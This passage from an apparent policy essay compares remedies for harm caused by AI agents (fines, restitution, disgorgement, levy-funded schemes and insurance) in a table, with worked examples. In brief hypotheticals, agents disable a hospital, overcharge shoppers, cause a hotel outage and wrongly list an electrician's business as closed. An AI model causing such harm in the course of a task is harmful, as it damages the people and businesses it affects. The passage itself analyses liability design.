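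AI accidents would also be harder to define and trace than reactor meltdowns. If an agent disabled a hospital, investigators might not be able to tell whose it was. If it ran on a model that anyone can download, there might be no insured operator. A scheme designed for rare disasters also wouldn't help shoppers who each lose $4.

### Paying the victim and charging the developer

The table compares how the tools affect victims and developers.

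| Tool | Does it pay victims? | Does it deter the developer? | Gap it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Usually not | Yes, if large enough | Near misses and hidden incidents |
| Restitution | Yes | Partly | Diffuse harm from overcharging |
| Disgorgement | Only if the court or a statute directs the money to them | Partly | Profitable breaches with no measurable loss |
| Fund with a flat levy | Yes | No | Harm from unidentified agents |
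| Fund with a levy based on risk | Yes | Yes, if someone can measure the risk | Diffuse harm and damage to shared resources |
| Victim's own insurance | Yes | No | Pure economic loss to businesses |
| Developer's compulsory insurance | Yes, if the developer is liable | Yes, if premiums depend on safety | Large losses that a developer could not pay alone |

If one tool charges the developer and another compensates the victim, the developer's payment need not equal the victim's loss, which is an advantage over damages. The outage cost the hotels $2 million but cost society only $400,000 plus repairs, so no single award of damages could both compensate the hotels fully and give the travel company the right incentive. Making the company pay for the repairs and a $400,000 fine would give it the right incentive, and the hotels' own insurance could pay them the $2 million.

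This arrangement isn't entirely fair, because the hotels have to buy insurance against somebody else's carelessness. It also does little for people without such insurance, like the electrician whose business an agent listed as closed. A fund or a right to sue would help him more.

A fine may be enough for a near miss. In the invented figures for the Medicare breach, the investigation cost A$200,000 but the expected harm was A$20 million. A government could fine the developer A$20 million and spend A$200,000 of it on the investigation. No patient would need compensation, because none had lost anything.
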